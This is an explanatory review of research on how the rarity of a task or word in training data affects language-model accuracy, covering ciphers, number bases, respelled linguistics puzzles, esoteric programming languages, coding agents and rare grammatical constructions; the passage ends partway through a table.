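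Pig Latin is the best test of how rarity affects accuracy when distance is nearly constant. It moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "story" becomes "orystay". Words that begin with a vowel take an extra syllable that depends on the variant. In the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-J, explicit mentions of Pig Latin used "-way" 68 times, "-ay" 46 times, "-yay" 26 times and "-hay" 8 times. GPT-4's accuracy in translating into these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. Sentences in the four variants are almost identical, so differences in difficulty or overall distance probably don't explain the gap. However, the counts are small and are only a proxy for GPT-4's training data, which is secret.

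### Common and uncommon answers

A coded message has only one correct solution, so whether that solution is a likely sentence shouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues explain why it could matter for a language model with Bayes' rule, by which

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, and how common an answer is would make no difference. When the model is uncertain about the cipher, the first factor is above zero for several answers, and the second factor then favours the most common one. Suppose the coded letters fit "owl" nine times as well as "own", but "own" is a thousand times as likely in the sentence. The products then have a ratio of 9 to 1,000, so "own" is the more probable answer. GPT-4 made this mistake when the correct solution was "Are they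 now building a bridge of their owl?" A model can behave this way without actually calculating with Bayes' rule.

To measure the effect, they used three sets of sentences. The first came from a news site. In the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and in the third they also shuffled the words. GPT-4's accuracy on the first and third sets was:

| Task | Ordinary sentence as the answer | Shuffled words as the answer |
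|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

A check of the cipher task showed that the coded inputs were about equally probable in all the sets, so the sets differed in how probable their answers were. In article swapping, the input and answer share most of their words, so the effects of their probabilities are hard to separate, although further experiments suggested that the answer's probability was responsible.

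Even ordinary sentences seldom occur twice in training data, so a low-probability answer does not necessarily appear less often than a more probable one. Shuffling a sentence makes the arrangement of its words unfamiliar but leaves the words as common as before, so it mainly increases distance. A test with acronyms comes closer to testing rarity, because the answers were single words that were either common, such as "STOPPED", or rare, such as "GAMELIN". All had seven letters and the same number of tokens, the units in which a model processes text. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 76% on common words to 67% on rare ones. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but unfamiliar arrangements seem to have reduced accuracy more than rare words did.

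McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count the items in a list. People write 30 more often than 29 or 31, although counting to 30 is no easier. The researchers compared GPT-4's accuracy on numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours with its accuracy on numbers one or two above or below. It was much more accurate on the common numbers, even though the two groups had the same average size. This comparison controls for difficulty much better than the multiplication experiment did. But a model that only estimated the length of a list and tended to answer with round numbers would also be right more often when the answer is 30, so the result may reflect a bias toward common answers rather than better counting.

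### Common and uncommon inputs

The probability of the input usually mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 13, and 11% of shuffled ones. The probability of the input had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy in reversing words, translating into Pig Latin or forming acronyms.

Coding and decoding are the same operation in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, because two shifts add up to the whole alphabet. Comparing them therefore holds complexity constant while changing how probable the output is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but coded only 21% correctly. It did worse when it had to produce improbable strings like "rirelguvat" instead of ordinary English.

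Birthdays were the exception. GPT-4 gave the right birth date for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often on web pages and 23% of those mentioned least often. Birthdays can only be memorised, and GPT-4 had probably not learned many of the rarer ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 also handled the cipher partly by memorising the coded forms of individual words.

### Arithmetic in unfamiliar bases

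A rare variant can also require a model to break a habit it learned from the common task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) calls such variants counterfactual because they change a condition that people normally take for granted. One of its 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine. To add 27 and 45, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. One then writes 3, carries 1 and adds 2 + 4 + 1 to get 7. The answer is 73, compared with 72 in base 10.

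| Base | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, step by step after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% | 87% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% | 89% |

A model could fail because it ignores the instruction about the base. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number that follows a given one, which requires carrying at the right point. GPT-4 was right at least 90% of the time in every base, so it mostly followed the instruction.

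Arithmetic in different number bases separates rarity from one kind of distance, which is how far a base is from 10. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to 10, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16. When GPT-4 gave only an answer, it did much better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11. When it reasoned step by step, it still did better in 8 and 16, but base 8 was only slightly ahead of base 11. Wu and colleagues did not count how often each base occurs in training data, but it is reasonable to assume that 8 and 16 are more common because they are used in computing.

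The paper acknowledges that the bases may differ in difficulty. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. However, GPT-4 did better in base 8, where sums are longer still, and in base 16, which needs six extra symbols. Difficulty may therefore explain some of the gap between base 10 and the rest, but not the order of the other bases.

A test on guitar chords gave more evidence that distance matters. GPT-4 was asked where to place the fingers for chords in standard and altered tunings. It was right for 48% of chords in standard tuning, 18% when the A string was raised to B, 8% when it was raised to C, and 2% when the D string was also raised to F. It was right for 23% in a common alternative tuning that lowers the lowest string from E to D. Apart from that tuning, accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved farther from the standard.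 But nobody counted how often each tuning appeared in the training data, so the more distant ones may also have been rarer.

GPT-4 also did worse on the rare variants of other tasks. Its accuracy on Python programs fell from 83% to 41% when list items were numbered from 1 instead of 0, counting only problems where the numbering matters. This variant changes one rule, whereas tests with entirely unfamiliar programming languages change far more. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 88% to 54% when the knights and bishops swapped places, and guessing would give 50%. In a task about melodies in a new key, the variant may be harder in itself, because a model might first recall the melody in its usual key and then convert it.

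Habit may be a separate cause of error. One task gave the positions of objects by compass directions, and its variant rotated the directions by 180 degrees. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly 98% of the time in the usual version and 9% in the variant, even though it could always state the new directions. PaLM-2, a Google model of the same period, scored 84% and 91%. The variant was equally complex for both models, so complexity alone can't explain GPT-4's drop. A stronger habit may be harder for a model to suppress, though the two models' training data may also have differed.

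Sixteen worked examples cut the gap between base-9 and base-10 addition from about 60 points to 12. They put similar problems in the prompt without changing how often base 9 occurred in training. Wu and colleagues stress that the gap remained and that further examples helped less and less. The size of the improvement still suggests that GPT-4 could do much of the procedure but often failed to apply it without help.

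### Puzzles in an invented spelling

In linguistics olympiads, school students receive a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, work out the grammar and translate new sentences. A person needs no knowledge of the language, but a model that has read a lot of it can skip the reasoning. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by changing the spelling of the language while preserving the logic of the puzzle.

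The 6,995 questions come from 82 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles and up to six respelled versions of each. Language names and other clues to the language's identity were removed. Experts wrote separate rules for which letters could be swapped in each puzzle, because random swaps could destroy the pattern a solver has to find.

Swapping letters in a puzzle can hide the pattern needed to solve it. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, with two more forms for the other vowels. "Ev" means house, so "evsiz" means without a house. If e changes places with o, and i with u, these words become "ov" and "ovsuz", and the vowels still match in the same way. If only e and o change places, "evsiz" becomes "ovsiz", and the vowel pattern is much harder to see. The rules for swapping letters preserved such patterns, along with names and any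 borrowed words that a solver might need to recognise. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the puzzles.

The best models scored around 59% on the original puzzles, and the highest score on the respelled ones was 48%, by OpenAI's GPT-5. Only exact answers counted. GPT-5 solved 81% of the respelled questions at the easiest level and about 31% at the hardest. It was also inconsistent across versions of the same question, and its overall score fell to 29% when Khouja and colleagues counted only its worst score on each question.

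The languages range from Japanese and Italian to ones with very little text online, so the benchmark comes close to varying rarity and distance separately. Respelling makes the text unfamiliar, and the choice of language changes how much the training data contains about it. Scores fell most for well-documented languages, by 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and 57 for the Italian one. At the two hardest levels, respelling lowered scores significantly more for puzzles in languages with more speakers.

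This is the opposite of what happened with facts from Wikipedia, where removing the source text lowered Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy more for rare facts than for popular ones. The difference makes sense because a question about a fact still names its subject, while a respelled puzzle hides the language. The model then can't use what it knows about that language, which lowers its accuracy more for Japanese than for a language it barely knows.

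This conclusion has two weaknesses. The number of speakers is a rough measure of the amount of text, since Finnish has only about five million speakers but a large presence online. Also, a model that scores 10% on an original puzzle can't lose more than 10 points, so hard puzzles in obscure languages may show small losses simply because the scores started low. Comparing scores on respelled puzzles from well-documented and obscure languages, at the same difficulty, would show whether exposure still helps once the language is disguised.

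### Whether the new spelling is harder

Strange spelling might make a puzzle harder for anyone. Khouja and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 172 university graduates who spoke only English. Each had up to 45 minutes to work on one of six easier puzzles, in either the original spelling or a new one. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. The difference was borderline significant, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.059 in two analyses.

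On the same six puzzles, reasoning models' scores fell about as much as people's did, so some of the models' drop may come from difficulty rather than missing knowledge. The trial deliberately used languages that people could not easily put through Google Translate, such as Warlpiri and Kabyle, so the models probably knew little about them either. It is weaker evidence about Japanese or Finnish, where the models' scores fell about ten times as much as people's did in the trial.

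Other checks support the explanation that respelling removes useful knowledge:

- **Missing context:** When the researchers withheld the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions, but only 2% of the respelled ones. For example, it translated a sentence into correct Welsh without any of the puzzle's data.
- **New puzzles:** On five puzzles from 2025 that were not yet online, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 25% to 15% after respelling, and GPT-4o's from 16% to 9%. Having seen the answers in training can't explain this.
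- **Tokens:** Unusual spellings also break into unusual tokens. Processing each letter separately did not improve the score of Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model. But its best score was only 9%, so this check is weak.

### Gaps that reasoning models have closed

Most of the models above answered directly or after a simple instruction to reason step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, released that September.

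The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared on the original tests. o1-preview formed 100% of acronyms correctly from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. Such high scores could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was again substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the answer was an unlikely sentence, but did equally well on both when the answer was a likely one.

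For acronyms and ciphers, o1-preview used far more reasoning tokens on the rare variant, even though its accuracy was almost the same. For the other three pairs of tasks, the number of tokens hardly differed. A model can therefore make up for a task's rarity by reasoning for longer, and an evaluation that records only accuracy would miss this.

o1-preview was still less accurate when the correct answer was uncommon. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. This 45-point gap was wider than GPT-4's 38-point gap, though o1-preview did much better overall. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is also generated text and so tends towards probable words, or that the model is more likely to select a line of reasoning with a plausible result. They propose letting models run code, which would apply the same shift however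 unusual the message.

More reasoning also helped on the respelled olympiad puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with thinking and 30% without it, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% at high effort and 13% at low effort. Respelling still clearly lowered the score of GPT-5, the highest-scoring model in that test. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to the size of the loss in the leading models of late 2026.

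## Programming languages that almost nobody uses

A rare programming language changes the whole notation of a task, whereas a rare cipher or number base changes only one rule. The problem can stay the same, so researchers can ask a model to solve it in Python, which is common in training data, and again in a language with very few users, then run both programs to check the answers.

EsoLang-Bench, which Sharma and Chopra published in March 2026 and revised in May, tests models on 80 short problems in five "esoteric" languages, which are languages that people invent as experiments or jokes. The problems have four levels of difficulty, and the easiest level includes adding two integers and reversing a string.

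| Language | What a program consists of | GitHub repositories | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight punctuation marks that change numbers in a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
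| Shakespeare | A play in which the dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 | 2.5% |

The repository counts cover projects that carried the language's name as a label on 4 May 2026. Labels are optional, so the true numbers are higher. The count for Whitespace could also include tools that tidy the spacing of ordinary code.

Even a very small program looks strange in these languages. In Python, this line prints the letter H:

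```
print("H")
```

In Brainfuck, this does the same:

```
++++++++[>+++++++++<-]>.
```

All the memory cells start at zero. The first eight plus signs set the first cell to 8, and the brackets repeat the commands inside them until that cell is back at zero. On each pass, the program moves right, adds 9 to the second cell, moves back and subtracts 1 from the first. The second cell ends at 8 × 9 = 72, which is the ASCII code for H, and the last two commands move there and print it. Working with numbers is much harder, because Brainfuck reads "12" as the characters "1" and "2" and a cell can't hold a value above 255.

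Each prompt contained the language's documentation and a description of the problem. A program counted as correct only if its output matched exactly on six hidden tests. In Python, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and two Chinese models missed one each. In the rare languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest level.

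Including three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. Feedback from an interpreter, the software that runs a program, helped more. With up to five rounds of feedback, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 9 of the 80 problems in Befunge-98 and 5 in Brainfuck. The March version of the paper gives the same two results for the older GPT-5.2, so it is unclear which model produced them.

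### Code that does not parse and code that is wrong

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20% of GPT-5.4 xhigh's attempts without feedback were invalid programs that the interpreter could not parse. More often, the program ran and gave the wrong output. For example, one model's first attempt at adding two integers in Brainfuck was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which adds the codes of two characters and prints the character with the resulting code.

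In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100% of attempts failed to parse. Some Shakespeare programs, for instance, gave lines to characters who had not been introduced.

Sharma and Chopra link the two patterns to scarcity. They say a model that has seen very little of a language can't produce its grammar, while one that has seen somewhat more can write valid code but can't express the algorithm in it. The counts don't quite fit this explanation, because Befunge-98 has fewer labelled repositories than Whitespace, yet its programs mostly parsed.

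The strictness of each language's grammar may explain more. Brainfuck ignores every character that is not a command and rejects only unmatched brackets, so a Brainfuck program is unlikely to fail at parsing. The breakdown of errors also varies between versions of the work. On the project page from March, Sharma and Chopra report that 59.2% of the errors in Shakespeare programs occur at runtime, after parsing.

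The score of zero in Whitespace is particularly hard to interpret. Models added visible text to their programs even when the prompt forbade it, and Sharma and Chopra report that the interpreter rejected these programs. But they also describe Whitespace as ignoring visible characters, so the interpreter may have been stricter than the language requires.

The solved examples raise another doubt, because they were problems from the benchmark. A model that copied the three Whitespace examples from its prompt should have scored 3 out of 80, unless the scoring excluded them, but every model scored zero. Sharma and Chopra checked that models could reproduce a correct Whitespace program when given it to continue, so the models' tokens were not the obstacle, but the format of the answers may have been.

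### Whether rarity explains the gap

Sharma and Chopra call the five languages out-of-distribution because programs in them are scarce. Programs in all five are on the web, however, so this scarcity is strictly a matter of rarity, not distance from the training distribution. The programs are also very different from ordinary code, but a repository count doesn't measure how different.

The larger difficulty is that these languages are odd on purpose. *Let's Take Esoteric Programming Languages Seriously* (2025) quotes a definition of them as languages designed to try out strange ideas, to make programming difficult or to amuse, rather than for practical work. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Hacker Folk Art of Esoteric Coding*, Brainfuck began as an experiment in how small a compiler could be, and Befunge as an experiment in jumping to another place in the code by pointing at it. A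 programmer new to both Python and Brainfuck would presumably find Python much easier. The low scores therefore have three possible explanations that are hard to separate: the model has seen few examples, the languages have an unfamiliar form, and they make simple things laborious.

An appendix to the paper answers the objection that the tasks are simply too hard. It offers four kinds of evidence:

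- AI systems have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- They have also made new discoveries in mathematics and algorithms.
- Models write good code in Rust and other mainstream languages that are less common than Python.
- In a test of recognising convex functions, scores fell gradually as the formulas became more deeply nested, from about 1.0 at a depth of 2 to about 0.2 at a depth of 100.

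Sharma and Chopra conclude that difficulty alone does not push leading models into single digits across a whole benchmark.

The mathematical results are barely relevant to the objection. They show that models can solve hard problems in familiar notation, whereas EsoLang-Bench sets easy problems in a notation that may make them hard. Rust is a better comparison because the problem can stay the same while the language becomes less common. But Rust is more conventional than Brainfuck as well as more common, since it has named variables, functions and built-in arithmetic, so good scores in Rust fit either explanation. The nesting result counts slightly against the argument because it shows that difficulty can bring a score very low, though gradually.

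One author also wrote working solutions to most of the problems, using only the documentation the models received. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not how much harder they are than the same tasks in Python. Sharma and Chopra make no claim about how a typical programmer would do.

They accept that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment, such as one using an artificial mini-language with syntax of matched complexity that models see in varying amounts during training. An easier step would be to compare rare languages that differ in design. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper, tests models on Minipy and Pyth, which are close relatives of Python, and on Rhokell and 0815, which are not. If models did much better on Minipy and Pyth at the same level of exposure, rarity could not be the whole explanation.

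### Reaching Brainfuck through Python

The scores changed completely within a few months. In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to six coding agents, which are models with software that lets them edit files and run commands (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). The agents worked through the 80 problems in order and kept their files from one problem to the next. They could test programs as often as they liked and submit three answers per problem, after which they learned only how many hidden tests had passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

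| Agent | Brainfuck | Whitespace | Befunge-98 | Shakespeare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3% | 88.8% | 13.8% | 21.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 81.3% | 5% | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 11.3% |

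When the researchers repeated each run twice, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems out of 80.

An interpreter alone doesn't account for the improvement. In the March tests, Sharma and Chopra had also tried two agents with interpreters, and the better one reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck. The strongest agents in June did something more effective, which the researchers call metaprogramming: they wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. A minimal example is

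```
print("+" * 72 + ".")
```

This Python line prints a Brainfuck program made of 72 plus signs and a full stop, which prints H when run. The agent has produced valid Brainfuck by writing only Python.

Nobody had told the agents to use this method. Claude Opus 4.6 turned to it on the fourth problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. It first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then built a small Python library that named the memory cells, tracked the current position and handled numbers digit by digit. The library produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed all six tests, and Opus kept using the library for later problems.

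The length of that program suggests that Brainfuck is harder to write than Python, where the same task takes one line. Solving the same problem in Brainfuck can require far more code, which gives a model many more chances to make a mistake, however many examples it has seen.

To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues required the two strongest agents to write the target language directly:

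| How the agent could write Brainfuck | Opus 4.6, solved out of 80 | GPT-5.4 xhigh, solved out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Through Python | 64 | 79 |
| Through JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Through Rust | 55 | 79 |
| Directly | 27 | 29 |

Any of the three familiar languages worked, so the benefit did not depend on Python. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply without generators.

Some of the drop may come from less testing, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line, which may also have made programs harder to test. In another experiment, Opus solved more problems when it could run the interpreter more often. Even so, 29 of 80 is far more than the 5 of 80 in the May revision, so the May figure understated how well GPT-5.4 xhigh could write Brainfuck directly.

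Weaker agents needed the generator itself, not just advice about it. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems unaided, 12 after reading a written summary of Opus's strategy, and 64 when it also received a library of Python helper code without any solved problems. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the summary and to 53 with the library. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library, so an agent still has to be able to use the code.

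The experiments did not change how much Brainfuck the models had seen in training. Sonnet's score rose more than fivefold because the helper code let it do most of the work in a language it handled well.

### Rarity and difficulty in a different order

Difficulty did not follow rarity among the four languages. Brainfuck was the most common, with 2,028 labelled repositories, about 16 times as many as Whitespace, but it was the hardest language, or tied for hardest, for every agent except Kimi K2.5. Sonnet 4.6 solved only 15% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with all of the Whitespace problems and 70% of those in Shakespeare, which has 11 repositories.

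The mismatch remains when Sharma and colleagues compare the number of files in each language with the number of Python files in a standard collection of public code. Brainfuck is again the most common, with about one file for every 100,000 Python files. Whitespace and Befunge-98 each have about one for every million, and Shakespeare has about one for every ten million.

The languages' designs offer a better explanation. Whitespace has ordinary instructions for reading, adding, multiplying and printing whole numbers. Each instruction is a fixed sequence of spaces, tabs and line breaks, so a short program can translate "add" into the right characters. Opus wrote an 84-line translator of this kind before it attempted the first Whitespace problem. Brainfuck has no such instructions, so an agent has to build the arithmetic from single steps, and a mistake in one position can ruin everything after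 it.

It is less clear how much the agents need the translator for Whitespace. On the project page, Sharma and colleagues state that the ban on generators barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, and that the agents already solved these languages without building one. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of what Opus did. If the ban made little difference, strong agents could also write Whitespace by hand once they could test it, and the zero in the earlier benchmark is even weaker evidence about their knowledge of the language.

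Four languages are too few to estimate the effect of rarity, and all of them are extremely rare compared with Python. A thousand times more Brainfuck in the training data would probably help, though this comparison doesn't test that. But among languages this rare, how a language works evidently matters more than whether it has a hundred repositories or two thousand.

A measurement of how far a task is from the training data is incomplete without a list of the tools the model could use. As text, a Brainfuck program is far from almost everything a model has read. But an agent that may write Python can avoid most of that distance, because it needs only familiar code and translation rules that it can test. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 99% of the Brainfuck problems when it could use this method and 36% of the same problems when it could not.

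Sharma and colleagues claim only that public code contains little of these languages, a more cautious claim than the original benchmark's. They don't claim that the languages are formally new to the strongest models, because they can't inspect those models' training data. For future tests, they propose inventing a new language and varying its unfamiliarity, its complexity and the available tools independently.

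### Popular languages on larger programs

Most programmers choose between practical languages, so it is useful to know whether popularity still matters among those. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent on two larger tasks in a range of languages. One task was to write a complete decoder for Zstd, a format for compressed files, from its specification, without seeing the tests or using the internet. The other was to reproduce the document converter Pandoc. The agent could use one set of tests while working on Pandoc, and Luu scored the result on another.

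More popular languages tended to give more correct and cheaper programs, but Luu describes the correlation as only weak to moderate. Relatively obscure languages tended to do poorly on both tasks. Assembly, the low-level language of processor instructions, also did poorly on both, and especially badly on Pandoc. Luu expected the agent to struggle with assembly because it is laborious for people too, so its low score, like Brainfuck's, may not come from a lack of examples.

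Some of the differences had narrow causes. Clojure, a less common language, did badly on Zstd largely because its usual conversion to bytes fails for values from 128 to 255. At medium effort, 36 of the agent's 40 Clojure programs failed tests for this reason, but at the highest effort setting only 5 did. Clojure also did much better on Pandoc, where the problem mattered less. More exposure to Clojure might have taught the model to avoid the mistake, but a count of Clojure programs would not have predicted that the mistake would matter so much more on Zstd than on Pandoc.

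This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Luu calls the work quick and probably flawed, and warns against drawing conclusions about any single language from two tasks. The effect of having more code on the web is also hard to separate from the effect of deliberate training, because AI companies probably build fewer practice tasks for obscure languages.

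## Rare words and constructions learned from their relatives

Several research groups have removed every example of a rare grammatical construction from a training corpus, left similar constructions in place, and tested whether small models trained on the rest still learned it. This reduces exposure to the construction to zero while keeping the test sentences fairly close to the training data. Outsiders can't do the same with a commercial model, for example by deleting every Clojure program from its training data and training it again.

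### A construction with no examples

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studied how models learn this construction. The study used BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a person might meet while growing up. The construction occurs 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of the corpus's utterances.

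They trained small language models on the full corpus and on a version without those examples. They then tested the models on 2,027 new sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each test compared the correct phrase with four faulty ones:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | a beautiful five days |
| Adjective and number swapped | a five beautiful days |
| No article | beautiful five days |
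| No adjective | a five days |
| No number | a beautiful days |

A model passed only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four others, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. The score was

score = (1/length) × log( p(phrase | preceding words) / p₀(phrase) )

Here p is the model's probability and p₀ is the probability based only on how common each word is, so a phrase doesn't score badly just for containing rare words.

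Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47%. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words passed none. Seeing the construction therefore added about 23 percentage points, but the models also learned a good deal about it from other sentences.

Misra and Mahowald also rewrote the examples in a scrambled order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus saw thousands of examples of an order unlike the rest of English, and passed only 37% of the equivalent tests on it. Models that saw no examples of the original order, which does resemble the rest of English, did better when tested on that order.

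The software that searched for the construction may have missed a few examples. To test whether this mattered, the researchers left 300 scrambled examples in the corpus to stand in for missed ones, and the results hardly changed.

To find out which sentences had helped the models learn the construction, the researchers removed other phrases from the training text along with it. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

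| Also removed | Number in the corpus | Effect on scores for the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few days" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| Phrases like "a few days" and "six months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough phrases to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random text, as a control | 571,874 | Smaller drop |

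Removing phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single unit made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. The researchers reported these effects as scores rather than as accuracy, so it is unclear how far accuracy would fall below 47%.

Some of what the language models learned was superficial. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". Balancing these frequencies also affected the simple model that counts four-word sequences. Removing phrases like "a few days" barely affected that model, so the language models must have learned something more abstract from those phrases.

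Finally, Misra and Mahowald divided the 2,448 examples into two halves, one with more varied words, and trained models on each. Models trained on the more varied half scored higher, except when only the number words were more varied. Both halves had the same number of examples, so the experiment changed diversity without changing exposure, much as one could do with documents about a fact.

### Finding the relatives

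Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched automatically for sentences that might help with each of 15 grammatical patterns. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training sentence counted for slightly more or less. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained the model again. This resembles similarity pruning of images, except that they chose examples by their estimated effect instead of their similarity.

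For every pattern, removing its influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a pattern's influential sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

The influential sentences resembled the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. They matched parts of the pattern's grammatical definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, but their word-overlap score was only 15 to 33% higher. Removing the sentences with the most similar words did less harm than removing the influential ones. A distance measure based on shared words would therefore miss much of what makes a sentence useful for learning grammar.

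The largest losses were mostly on patterns the models had not learned well in the first place, so the median is a better guide than the extremes. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues also tested influence functions directly in *Under the Influence* (2026), on models trained with up to 5.6 billion tokens. They found that high-influence examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question.

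Related words and constructions don't always help a model learn a rare one. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the training data. When an invented word came directly before "loves herself", models learned to use it with "herself". When "helping the child" came in between, they didn't learn this, even though the longer sentence contains the same information about the word.

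### How often a verb has to appear

A model can learn a grammatical rule without learning enough about a particular word to apply the rule to it. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, chose verbs that agreed with their subjects. The test sentences were grammatical but deliberately nonsensical, such as one about an "isometry" that "markets" an island, so that meaning gave little help.

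They removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the training data, then put some back so that each verb's singular and plural forms appeared a set number of times. They trained a new BERT for each frequency. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Appearances of each verb form | Error if subject and verb had appeared together | Error if they had not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 50.1% |
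| 10 | 43.7% | 45.1% |
| 30 | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 14.5% |

The verb's frequency had a large effect, but whether its combination with the subject was new hardly mattered. The high 63.4% figure comes from only 672 sentences. Wiedemer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested CLIP on new combinations of objects.

A model that had only memorised pairs of words would do no better than chance on new ones, so BERT had learned something more general. To find out why it still failed on rare verbs, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on its internal representations. The classifiers identified whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb equally well however rare the verb was. But they often failed to identify the number of a rare verb form itself, so BERT seemed to have learned the agreement rule but not whether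 those forms were singular or plural.

BERT's vocabulary probably made this harder. Each verb form was a single token, so BERT had no access to the spelling that links "reveals" to other singular verbs ending in "s".

Exposure to one form of a word could also cause errors on another. In Wikipedia, "combat" appears 102 times as often as "combats", and BERT tended to choose the more common form even when it was wrong. To confirm that frequency caused such errors, Wei and colleagues kept one form's count fixed and increased the other's. Errors rose on the form whose count was fixed, although the classifiers could still identify it as singular or plural. A word's own count therefore doesn't capture the full effect of frequency.

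### Rare words in small and large models

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 models handle rare words. Half the models were trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. A model answered correctly if it gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a wrong one. In the test of meaning, for example, the wrong sentences had a boat sleeping on a mat and a cat sailing on the sea. The table shows how much average accuracy fell between the most common words and the rarest. The rarest words in the test of meaning appeared once in the training data, and those in the other tests never appeared in it.

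| Test | Example of an error | Drop after 10 million words | Drop after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
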